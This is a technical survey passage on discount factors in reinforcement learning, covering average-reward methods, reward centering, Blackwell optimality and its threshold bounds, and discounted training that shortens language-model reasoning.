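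Mustafin and colleagues therefore measure the *span* of the errors, the largest error minus the smallest. They tested value iteration on a nine-state problem and a randomly generated ten-state problem. Even at γ = 0.999, the span fell much faster than γⁿ. They prove that it always falls faster than γⁿ if there is only one optimal policy and, under that policy, the agent eventually stays within a single group of states and keeps revisiting all of them. The 4,603 sweeps are enough for any problem, but many problems need far fewer.

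In *policy iteration*, which Howard introduced, the planner calculates the exact values of one policy, switches to any actions that are better according to those values, and repeats. No policy can recur once the planner has improved on it, and there are finitely many policies, so the method reaches an exact answer in a finite number of rounds. Each round requires solving a system with one equation per state.

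### What breaks at γ = 1

If γ is 1, the proof shows only that a sweep doesn't increase the difference between two sets of guesses. In the one-state example, the update becomes V ← 1 + V, so V grows forever. If the reward is 0 instead, the update becomes V ← V, and every number is a solution.

Suppose the robot in the corridor receives no penalty for taking steps, so its only reward is the 10 for reaching the charger. Without discounting, both cells are worth 10, because a robot that keeps moving forward will eventually arrive. But waiting one step also leaves the robot in a cell worth 10, so the update gives "wait" and "forward" the same value. A robot that always breaks the tie by waiting will never reach the charger.

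Without discounting, repeated sweeps can also fail to correct a wrong guess. Suppose both cells start with a guess of 20. Waiting then appears to be worth 20, while going forward from the nearer cell is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The maximum is 20 in both cells, so every sweep leaves the guess unchanged. With γ = 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 after the first sweep, and the guesses would keep falling towards the right answer.

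Subtracting 1 from the robot's reward at each step, as in the original example, solves the problem without discounting. Waiting forever then has a total reward of minus infinity, and the update has a single solution, 9.75 for the nearer cell and 8.5 for the farther one. Discounting is therefore unnecessary in tasks that end, provided that every policy that might never finish has a total reward of minus infinity.

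Calculating the value of a single policy is also harder without discounting. The policy's values satisfy (I − γP)V = r, where P is its transition matrix and I is the identity matrix. If γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. At γ = 1, adding the same number to every value leaves the left side unchanged, because each row of P sums to 1, so the equation has either no solution or infinitely many. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a common form of temporal-difference learning also relies on the inverse of I − γP, which doesn't exist at γ = 1.

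### Unknown structure and noisy estimates

The contraction proof doesn't depend on how the states are connected, which is useful for a learning program that isn't given the transition probabilities. Suppose a policy may lead a robot into either of two rooms it can't leave, and the robot earns 1 per step in one room and 2 in the other. Its long-run average reward depends on which room it enters. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that simpler average-reward algorithms assume a single average for all states, and using them requires knowing or guessing whether this is true. A discounted method works whether or not all states have the same average.

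Discounting also limits how much of the future a program has to simulate. At γ = 0.99, it can stop after 459 steps and be wrong by at most 1% of the largest possible total.

The remaining technical reason for discounting is that it reduces noise. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy by estimating how much each action increases the rewards that follow it. Over a long future, most of those rewards have little to do with the action, but their random variation still affects the estimate. A lower γ reduces this effect by giving distant rewards less weight. However, it also introduces a systematic error, called bias, because it undercounts the action's real long-term effects.

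Suppose an action causes a reward of 10 after 100 steps. All other rewards average zero, and every reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The program estimates the action's effect by adding up the discounted rewards that follow.

| Discount factor γ | Average estimate (true effect: 10) | Standard deviation of one estimate | Runs needed for a standard error of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
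| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 500 |

At γ = 0.9 the program needs few runs to get a precise estimate, but the estimate misses almost the whole effect, and more runs won't correct it. At γ = 0.999 the estimate captures 90% of the effect but requires about 100 times as many runs. The undercounting is an error only if the designer wants the undiscounted total. If the process has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the γ = 0.9 value of 0.0003 is the correct expected effect.

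## What changes when an agent maximizes average reward instead?

A designer who wants the most reward over a long run can drop the discount factor γ and have the agent maximize its average reward per step, the growth rate that Bellman studied in 1957. But one-time gains and losses don't affect this average, and the algorithms' updates no longer have the contraction property that makes discounted updates converge.

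### Gain and bias

The *gain* of a policy, g, is its long-run average reward per step. The *bias* of a state, h(s), is the total head start that the policy earns from that state relative to the average:

g = lim (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n → ∞

h(s) = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …]

If the running total in the second formula keeps cycling instead of settling, h(s) is its long-run average, as in average overtaking.

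Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example in which an agent visits three states, A, B and C, in a fixed loop. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give 0, so the gain is 1. Starting from A, the rewards minus the gain repeat the sequence 2, −1, −1. Their running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0, which average 1, so h(A) = 1. The same calculation gives h(B) = −1 and h(C) = 0.

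The bias of a state equals the next reward, minus the gain, plus the bias of the state that follows. For the best policy this gives the average-reward Bellman equation:

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) ]

At state A, for example, both sides equal 2, since 1 + 1 = 3 − 1.

Gain and bias also explain what a discounted value consists of. Splitting every reward into the gain and the remainder gives

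v_γ(s) = Σ γᵗ E[rₜ] = Σ γᵗ g + Σ γᵗ (E[rₜ] − g)

The first sum is g/(1−γ). The second approaches h(s) as γ approaches 1, so

v_γ(s) ≈ g/(1−γ) + h(s)

Blackwell proved in 1962 that the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. For state A, the formula gives 11 at γ = 0.9 and 101 at γ = 0.99, while the exact values are 11.07 and 101.01.

In take-or-invest, taking has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Investing has a gain of 2 and a bias of −18, which matches its total shortfall of 18 under Ramsey's method. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives investing a value of 182, close to the exact 183. The formula is less accurate at lower discount factors, and it gives a tie between the two options at an effective horizon of 18 steps, when the true figure is about 13.5.

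### What the average leaves out

A one-time reward or loss of any size adds nothing to an average over endless steps. Suppose the offer to invest stays open, and an agent takes 1 per step for 1,000 steps before investing. Its gain is 2, the same as if it had invested immediately. But its bias is −1,018 instead of −18, so its total is 1,000 smaller from then on. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the average is the same whether or not a policy collects a lot at the beginning. A policy that invests with probability 1/1,001 at each step also has a gain of 2, although it waits 1,000 steps on average. An agent that compares biases when gains are equal would invest immediately.

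The problem disappears if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. The agent then repeats any mistake forever, and the losses lower its average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend average reward for tasks of this kind.

In tasks that end, average reward cannot distinguish between policies that eventually finish, because they all have the same gain. Once the robot in the corridor reaches its charger, it receives 0 forever, so its gain is 0 whether it took two steps or 1,000.

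Dewanto and Gallagher add a reset step that sends the agent back to the start, which turns the episodes into an endless loop. A robot that starts two cells from the charger and always goes forward then collects 8.5 every 3.5 steps on average, a gain of about 2.4 per step. In tests on two tasks, Q-learning with resets and average reward reached the same performance as Q-learning on the undiscounted total, but faster. The two criteria can rank episodes differently, though. An episode that yields 12 in nine steps has a higher total than one that yields 10 in four, but counting the reset step, the first earns 1.2 per step and the second earns 2.

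### Why the updates are harder to analyse

As with other undiscounted values, adding the same number to every bias gives another solution of the Bellman equation. The update never brings two such solutions closer together, so it is not a contraction. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that this is true for any norm (a measure of size) used to compare the solutions.

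*Relative value iteration* removes the extra solutions by subtracting the value of one reference state from all the others after each sweep, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. In the three-state loop, starting from zeros, the first three sweeps without subtraction give A, B and C the values (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 3). Every value has then risen by 3 and the differences between them are zero again, so the differences cycle forever. One remedy is to give the agent a 50% chance of staying where it is at each step, while it still receives the usual reward for that state. This breaks the cycle without changing the gain.

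The equation also assumes that every state has the same gain. This is true of a policy that eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts, and keeps revisiting them. If every policy does so, the problem is *unichain*. The robot's problem isn't unichain, because it may enter either of two rooms that it can't leave, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 2. If it is equally likely to enter either room, its gain at the entrance is 1.5. When gains differ between states, calculating them requires a second equation, which sets each state's gain equal to the expected gain of the next state.

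A weaker condition is enough for finding the best policy. If the robot can walk between the rooms, the gain of the policy "stay in this room" still depends on where the robot starts. But the best policy always goes to the better room, so the best achievable gain is 2 from every starting state. Problems like this are *weakly communicating*, which means the agent can travel between any two states, except possibly some that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

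### From Howard to differential methods

Howard's policy iteration works with gain and bias as well as with discounted values. In an example adapted from *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), an agent at a junction can go left and receive 1 on the first step, or go right and receive 2 on the fifth. Both routes return to the junction after five steps, so the gain is 0.2 for going left and 0.4 for going right.

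1. The planner starts with the policy "go left", which has a gain of 0.2, and sets the junction's bias to 0. After one step to the left, four steps without reward remain, so the bias there is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8. After one step to the right, the reward of 2 is still to come, so the bias is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.
2. At the junction, going left is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and going right is worth 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. The planner switches to "go right".
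3. The gain is now 0.4. Repeating the calculation gives −0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so the planner keeps the policy and stops.

The gain acts as a price on time here, because every step costs the agent what it could earn on average.

Anton Schwartz's *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (1993) applies this idea in *R-learning*, an algorithm modelled on Q-learning. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (Schwartz, 1993), describes a problem with Q-learning that he calls "ramping". When γ is close to 1, the estimates have to climb from zero to about g/(1−γ), and errors during the long climb can hide the much smaller differences between actions.

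R-learning stores a number R(s,a) for each state and action, and a running estimate of the gain, ρ. After each step it makes up to two changes:

- It moves R(s,a) part of the way towards r − ρ + max R(s′,a′).
- If a was the action that currently looks best, it moves ρ part of the way towards r + max R(s′,a′) − max R(s,a′).

The program skips the second change after exploratory actions because their rewards don't reflect the policy it is learning. Since the adjusted rewards average about zero, the estimates stay near zero without a discount factor.

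Schwartz reported that R-learning greatly improved on Q-learning in some simple cases, but did not prove that it converges. *Model-free Learning With Average Reward* notes that R-learning appears not to converge in some problems, though several researchers preferred it because average reward was closer to what they wanted.

*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) adapts R-learning to actions that take different lengths of time. It estimates the gain as a modified harmonic mean of each action's reward per unit of time, and reports better results than earlier methods when rewards and durations keep changing. However, this mean can differ from the actual rate of reward. An agent that earns 1 in one hour and 10 in the next averages 5.5 per hour, but the harmonic mean of 1 and 10 is about 1.8.

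*Differential* methods update the estimated gain, ρ, after every step, including exploratory ones. The same error, r − ρ + max R(s′,a′) − R(s,a), corrects both R(s,a) and ρ. If ρ is too low, the errors tend to be positive and raise it. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that a differential version of Q-learning converges. One earlier algorithm had a valid proof but required facts about the problem that a learning program doesn't usually have, and another published proof was wrong.

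Correcting ρ in this way is useful when a program learns about one policy while following another. Naik, Wan and colleagues tested this in a row of seven states, where leaving by the right end gives a reward of 7 and leaving by the left end gives 1. The program had to evaluate a policy that moves left or right with equal probability and has a gain of 0.25, but it learned from an agent that went right 70% of the time. A running average of the rewards settled around 0.5, because the agent spent more time near the better end. The differential estimate was much closer to 0.25.

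### Reward centering

*Reward centering* still discounts, but subtracts an estimate of the average reward, or gain g, from each reward before the update. This removes the large term g/(1−γ) from every value and leaves approximately the bias, without changing which action is best.

Naik, Wan and colleagues tested Q-learning on a queue of jobs, with and without centering. The agent accepts or rejects each job and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each one it accepts. The number of servers is limited, and busy servers become free at random. The table shows the typical size of the values the agent learned.

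| Discount factor γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

Without centering, the values were close to 2.7/(1−γ) at γ = 0.9 and 0.99. That formula gives 2,700 at γ = 0.999, but the values had reached only about half of that, which looks like the slow climb Schwartz described. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at high discount factors. The centered version performed at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every γ and did not get worse as γ approached 1.

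Centering also makes a program insensitive to a constant added to every reward. In an endless task, adding 8 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but adds 8/(1−γ) to every value. When the researchers added constants between −8 and 8, ordinary Q-learning learned at very different speeds, while the centered version behaved much the same each time. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests centering with larger neural-network methods and reports that, in one comparison on simulated robots, it improved reward per step by about 11% on average.

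Centering can make rewards uninformative in a task that ends. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 turns every reward into 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer increases the agent's return.

### Is discounting futile in endless tasks?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in their textbook that discounting is futile in tasks that never end when a program can only approximate the values of states. A program that stores a separate entry for every state can represent a policy that is best in all of them. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states may be unable to represent that policy, and of two policies it can represent, each may be better in some states. To choose between them, the designer needs a single score, such as a weighted average of the discounted values.

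An obvious choice is to weight each state by d(s), the fraction of time that the policy spends there in the long run. These fractions have the property that Σ d(s) p(s′|s) = d(s′), where the sum is over s, because taking one more step doesn't change them. Writing r(s) for the expected reward in state s, the score J is

J = Σ d(s) v_γ(s)

= Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ d(s) Σ p(s′|s) v_γ(s′)

= g + γ Σ d(s′) v_γ(s′)

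= g + γJ

so J = g/(1−γ). For any γ below 1, the policy with the highest score is the one with the highest gain, and changing γ only rescales the scores. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan had already derived this equation in 1994.

Each reward counts once at full weight in the state where the agent receives it, once with weight γ in the state before, once with weight γ² in the state before that, and so on. Early and late rewards therefore get the same total weight, 1/(1−γ). Naik, Shariff and colleagues point out that early and late rewards also get equal total weight under any other discount weights that have a finite sum and don't depend on the state.

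The junction example shows the effect at γ = 0.5, where the agent strongly prefers early rewards:

| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value at the junction | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Average discounted value over the five states on the route | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Going left looks about eight times better at the junction, but going right is twice as good when averaged over the whole route, which exactly matches the gains.

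Despite this result, γ still affects what a program does. Q-learning chooses the action with the highest discounted value in its current state, so at the junction it goes left whenever γ is below about 0.84. Naik, Shariff and colleagues conclude that such a program isn't maximizing any sensible overall score, and recommend average reward for endless tasks. They add that moving γ close to 1 is a poor substitute, because learning becomes unstable and nobody knows in advance how close γ needs to be.

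The main reply is that the argument depends on the weights. Many policy-gradient methods instead maximize the expected discounted value from a fixed set of starting states, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that the equation then holds only approximately. If the agent always starts at the junction, going left scores 1.03 and going right scores 0.13 at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 going left scores 2.4 and going right scores 3.2. The ranking therefore depends on γ, and the fixed starting point gives the agent a single score to maximize even if the program can only approximate the values.

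Naik, Shariff and colleagues answer that an agent with an endless life may never see its starting states again, so those states deserve no special treatment. This is reasonable for a program that routes internet traffic for years, but less convincing when an early decision can't be reversed. In take-or-invest, the agent never returns to the choice or to the nine steps without reward, so both have zero long-run weight. With states weighted this way, investing scores 2/(1−γ) and taking scores 1/(1−γ), however long the delay before the investment produces reward. Discounting was supposed to take that delay into account. The weights also differ between policies, so each policy is scored on the states it visits.

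The futility argument therefore applies to designers who already care only about the long-run average. For them, γ is at most a setting of the algorithm. But someone who discounts because of an interest rate or a risk of breakdown wants to know the value from the present state, which does depend on γ.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Theory for average reward has lagged behind theory for discounting, partly because discounted guarantees often become useless as γ approaches 1. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) notes that some error bounds grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon. Converting a discounted value into an average divides by the effective horizon only once, so these bounds still go to infinity as γ approaches 1. Recent papers therefore analyse average reward directly or change γ during learning.

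Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*. They study ordinary Q-learning in weakly communicating problems, using a simulator that can sample every action in every state. If the program adjusts its discount factor and learning rate on a suitable schedule, the number of samples it needs to estimate the best gain to within ε grows as 1/ε³. The previous guarantee for this kind of Q-learning grew as 1/ε⁵, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples instead of 32. Several programs that share their estimates can also divide the work equally.

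Finding a good policy is harder than estimating the best gain, and their guarantee for finding one still grows as 1/ε⁵. In 2025, Lee and colleagues published a more complicated algorithm that needs only about 1/ε², the best rate any method can achieve.

Tian and colleagues study how to evaluate a fixed policy. The biases average to zero when weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run, and they use this fact to select one of the infinitely many solutions to the Bellman equation. Their main algorithm has to multiply two averages, and estimating both from one run would introduce a systematic error, so it learns from two independent runs of the same process. It always converges to the same answer. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, compared with the fourth power for most earlier methods, so a tenfold increase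 in difficulty multiplies the samples by 100 instead of 10,000.

Arda and Eryilmaz analyse *policy mirror descent*, a family of methods that gradually shift a policy towards better actions. They prove that the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible average shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, down to a limit set by errors in the estimated values. The number of samples needed depends on the mixing time t, roughly how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. With S states and A actions, the best earlier bound for such methods grew as S·A·t³, and theirs grows as S·t³ + S·A·t². For 100 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 100, the new bound is about nine times smaller, ignoring constants. They also prove that no method can estimate the values with substantially fewer samples.

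Their main results require every policy to keep visiting every state. Work by Lee and Ryu from the same period allows policies that settle into different sets of states, but its bound on the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε². Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by 64 instead of four.

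## How close to 1 must the discount factor be for a policy to be far-sighted?

An average-reward agent accounts for the endless future but ignores one-time gains and losses. Discounting with γ close to 1 also counts those gains and losses, but Naik, Shariff and colleagues objected that nobody knows in advance how close γ needs to be. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some γ below 1 is always close enough if there are finitely many states and actions. His proof doesn't show how close that is, and the answer varies enormously from one problem to another.

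### Why the best policy stops changing

A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if, for every γ close enough to 1, no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. In take-or-invest, investing is Blackwell-optimal because it is better than taking for every γ above about 0.926. If the offer stays open, only investing immediately is Blackwell-optimal, although waiting 1,000 steps first gives the same average reward.

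*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that such a policy always exists. The values of a fixed policy solve the linear equations (I − γP)V = r, so by Cramer's rule each value is a ratio of two determinants, both of which are polynomials in γ. For the robot in the corridor, going forward from the cell next to the charger is worth 7.8/(1 − 0.2γ), and waiting forever is worth −1/(1 − γ).

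The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, and a polynomial has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. In any given state, the values of two policies therefore either are equal for every γ or cross only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many states and stationary policies, there is a last crossing, at some γ below 1. The ranking of policies never changes above that γ, so a policy that is best for one higher γ is best for all of them.

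Brown University's *Blackwell Optimality* uses the same fact in a proof by contradiction. With finitely many policies, at least one must be optimal for an infinite sequence of discount factors rising towards 1. If that policy isn't Blackwell-optimal, some other policy must beat it from some fixed state for another such sequence. The two policies' values from that state would then cross infinitely often, which is impossible because both are ratios of polynomials in the discount factor.

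In the abstract that Celebratio Mathematica reprints, Blackwell called his results for the undiscounted case "slightly beyond those of Howard, though still not complete".

With infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. It should collect at step 3 if γ is 0.9 and at step 31 if γ is 0.999. The best step keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is best for every γ close to 1.

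Some infinite problems do have a Blackwell-optimal policy. The Brown University notes describe a server with two classes of customers, who can form a queue of any length. Serving a first-class customer brings a larger reward, and the server cannot interrupt a job. At high discount rates, it can be best to stay idle when only second-class customers are waiting, in case a first-class customer arrives. At low enough rates, it is always best to serve them if the server can keep up with demand.

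The existence proof also assumes that the agent maximizes an expected sum. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider agents that score a random discounted total S by (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where a negative θ means that the agent dislikes risk. Such an agent is less averse to small risks than to large ones, and discounting makes later rewards smaller, so its best action in a given state can change over time. There are infinitely many policies that change over time, so there may be no last crossing. A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. For any step n, if γ is close enough to 1, using the agent's rule for step n forever would achieve the best long-run average under its risk-adjusted score.

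### From average reward to Blackwell optimality

In 1969 Arthur Veinott described a ladder of criteria that begins with average reward and ends with Blackwell optimality. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, explain it using the discount rate ρ, which equals (1−γ)/γ. When ρ is small, the discounted value v of a policy from a given state satisfies

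γv = g/ρ + h + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …

where g is the gain and h is the bias. Multiplying v by γ simplifies the formula and doesn't affect which policy is better. In take-or-invest, taking gives exactly 1/ρ, and investing gives

2/ρ − 18 + 90ρ − 330ρ² + …

As ρ approaches 0, each term becomes negligible compared with the one before it. To compare two policies for γ close to 1, we therefore compare their gains, then their biases if the gains are equal, then c₁, and so on. Veinott's criteria differ in how many of these terms they include.

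| Veinott's level | What the criterion compares |
|---|---|
| −1 | Gain |
| 0 | Gain, then bias |
| 1 | Gain, then bias, then c₁ |
| d | Everything up to c_d |
| All levels | Blackwell optimality |

In a problem with n states, a policy that is optimal at level n−2 is also Blackwell-optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that a level proportional to √n is enough if the problem has no randomness and rewards of limited size.

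Average overtaking, the criterion that Jonsson's axioms lead to, stops at level 0. Suppose an agent can receive either rewards of 1, −1, 0, 0, … or rewards of 0 forever. Both streams have a gain and bias of 0, so average overtaking treats them as equally good. But the first has a discounted value of 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so only it is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell optimality therefore keeps a preference for early rewards, but only to break ties.

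### An error about the threshold

One way to look for a Blackwell-optimal policy is to choose a high γ and solve the discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik found that earlier papers had misunderstood how high γ must be. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, and all later rewards are 0:

- Action A gives 1 immediately, so it is worth 1.
- Action B gives 0, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
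- Action C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

| Discount factor γ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | A and B tie |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | A and B tie |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C tie |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | A |

Action A is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, so it is Blackwell-optimal. But C ties with A at γ = 0.75, so a program that solves the problem there may return C, which is worse than A at every other γ. The *Blackwell discount factor*, the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, is 0.75 in this example.

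In several papers, researchers including Dewanto and Gallagher had suggested that any γ above 0.5 would be safe in a case like this. They had confused the value of γ from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal with the value from which no other policy can tie with it. Between these values, other policies can tie only at isolated values of γ, so the error would rarely matter if programs calculated exactly. But approximate calculations can also go wrong near a tie. At γ = 0.76, C is worse than A by less than 0.0002, so a program that calculates values to within 0.001 could return either.

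If there are several Blackwell-optimal policies, it doesn't matter which one a program finds. Their values are ratios of polynomials in γ that are equal for every γ close to 1, and two such ratios that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

Raising γ until the best policy stops changing also doesn't guarantee that γ has passed the threshold. For any even number of points between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a problem with two policies in which the better policy changes at exactly those points. The best policy may therefore stay the same over a long range of discount factors and then change again.

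### How high can the threshold be?

No single γ below 1 is high enough for every problem, even with two states and no randomness. In the conference version of their paper, Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an agent that can receive 0 forever, or take a reward of −1 once and then receive ε per step forever. The second option is better when γ is above 1/(1+ε), or equivalently when the discount rate is below ε. The threshold is about 0.99 if ε is 0.01, and about 0.999999 if ε is one millionth. A general bound on the threshold must therefore depend on how small the differences between rewards or probabilities can be.

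Their 2023 bound applies to problems with n states in which every reward and transition probability is a multiple of 1/m, and no reward is larger than R/m in absolute value. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N)

N = 2n − 1

L = 2n · R · m^(2n) · 4ⁿ

To derive the bound, they show that each crossing point is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The polynomial's degree is at most N, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most L. 1 is also a root, and a 1979 theorem by S. M. Rump gives a minimum distance between any two different roots, so no crossing below 1 can be closer to 1 than that distance.

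With two states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, N is 3 and L is 64. This gives η ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the guaranteed discount factor is about 1 − 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, and its effective horizon is about 26 million steps. Working through the possible rewards shows that the true threshold in these problems is never above 1/2.

In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues published a much sharper bound by changing this method in two ways. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough because a policy is optimal if no single-state change improves it. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. They also use ρ instead of γ as the variable, so they need to know how close a root can be to 0 instead of 1.

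The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a bound on how small a positive root can be. If H is the largest absolute value among the coefficients, every positive root is at least 1/(2H). The lowest-order nonzero coefficient is a whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1, and if ρ were less than 1/(2H), the remaining terms would be too small to cancel it.

Suppose that rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value and that transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. For the discount rate ρ at the threshold, the new bound is

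1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, k)

where k is (n+1)/2, rounded down if necessary, and C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n+1. The effective horizon is 1/ρ + 1. For the two-state problems, 1/ρ is at most 12, so any γ above 12/13, or about 0.923, is safe.

They also give a lower bound, using a problem that resembles guessing the combination of a lock. The agent can do nothing and receive 0 forever, or accept a negative reward for an attempt to open the lock. An attempt succeeds only if the agent guesses n−1 digits correctly in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any wrong guess sends it back to the start. Once the lock is open, the agent receives 1 per step forever.

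Suppose a lock has six digits, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each digit, and each attempt carries a penalty of 1. The agent will accumulate a penalty of about a million on average before the lock opens, so trying is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is above about a million steps.

| Problem | Effective horizon actually needed | Guarantee from 2026 | Guarantee from 2023 |
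|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, no randomness, rewards −1, 0 or 1 | At most 2 | 13 | 26 million |
| Take-or-invest with an open offer (10 states) | 13.5 | 1,849 | About 10¹⁵⁴ |
| Six-digit lock (7 states) | About 1 million | About 280 million | About 10²⁷⁴ |

The figures for take-or-invest use rewards of −1, 0 and 1, which come from subtracting 1 from every reward. This doesn't change the ranking of policies. The true threshold for take-or-invest is low, as the table shows, but the guarantees are high because they have to hold for the hardest problem of the same size.

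The lock shows that any general bound must include the factor M^(n−1), so the necessary horizon can grow exponentially with the number of states. Without randomness, M is 1 and this factor disappears, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that the horizon can still grow faster than any power of n. For rewards of limited size, the logarithm of the worst-case horizon grows at least as fast as (n log n)^(1/3) and at most as fast as √n · log n, ignoring constants. The exact growth rate is still unknown.

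A designer who wants only the highest average reward can use a lower γ. In problems with no randomness and n ≥ 5 states, 1/ρ never needs to exceed 4W · C(n+1, 3). For 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this bound is about 670,000, while the general formula for Blackwell optimality gives about 8 × 10²⁹.

### What the bounds mean for computation

The amount of work a high threshold requires depends on the method. Value iteration needs about 4.6 sweeps per step of effective horizon to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error, so the 2026 guarantee for the lock requires about 1.3 billion sweeps. Learning from experience can take even more work. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some learning methods the work grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

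Linear programming, which finds the best values by solving a system of linear inequalities, is much less sensitive to how close γ is to 1. Its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write down γ, and even a horizon of 10²⁷⁴ steps needs only a few hundred digits. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Earlier methods worked through Veinott's levels one by one, or solved a linear program whose entries were infinite series instead of numbers. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation of either.

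These methods require the exact transition probabilities, which a learning program doesn't have. A designer could estimate them from data, but more data would weaken the guarantee. With ten states and 1,000 observations of each action in each state, M could be 1,000, which would make M^(n−1) equal to 10²⁷. In practice, designers have to choose γ by trial and error.

### Shorter reasoning in language models

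*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more computing time, but training with the usual γ = 1 does not reward brevity, so the paper uses discounting to encourage shorter reasoning.

Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and L the average length of the correct responses in tokens. If a correct response of τ tokens is worth γ^(τ−1) and a wrong one is worth 0, the expected score for γ close to 1 is approximately

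p − (1−γ) · p · (L−1)

The error in this approximation is at most (1−γ)² · (H−1)(H−2)/2, where H is the maximum length. As γ approaches 1, the second term becomes negligible compared with any difference in p. A Blackwell-optimal policy must therefore have the highest accuracy the model can achieve and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest average correct response. In Veinott's terms, accuracy is the bias, and length first matters at level 1.

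The theorem doesn't cover the length of wrong answers, which score 0 regardless of length. It also assumes a finite set of policies. A model's probabilities can vary continuously during training, so the researchers apply the theorem to the model at test time, when it always chooses its most probable next token.

If γ is too low, a less accurate policy can win. They illustrate this with three policies, to which we can give numbers:

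- The *direct* policy is always right. It takes three steps 80% of the time and four steps otherwise.
- The *slow* policy is always right. It takes three steps 40% of the time and four steps otherwise.
- The *hasty* policy takes two steps and is right 90% of the time.

| Discount factor γ | Direct | Slow | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.81 |

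Without discounting, the direct and slow policies tie. The direct policy is best for any γ between about 0.915 and 1, and the hasty policy is best below that.

With responses of realistic length, γ must be much closer to 1. Suppose one policy is right 91% of the time and always uses 218 tokens, while another is right 90% of the time and always uses 170. The more accurate policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9998, which corresponds to an effective horizon of more than 4,300 tokens.

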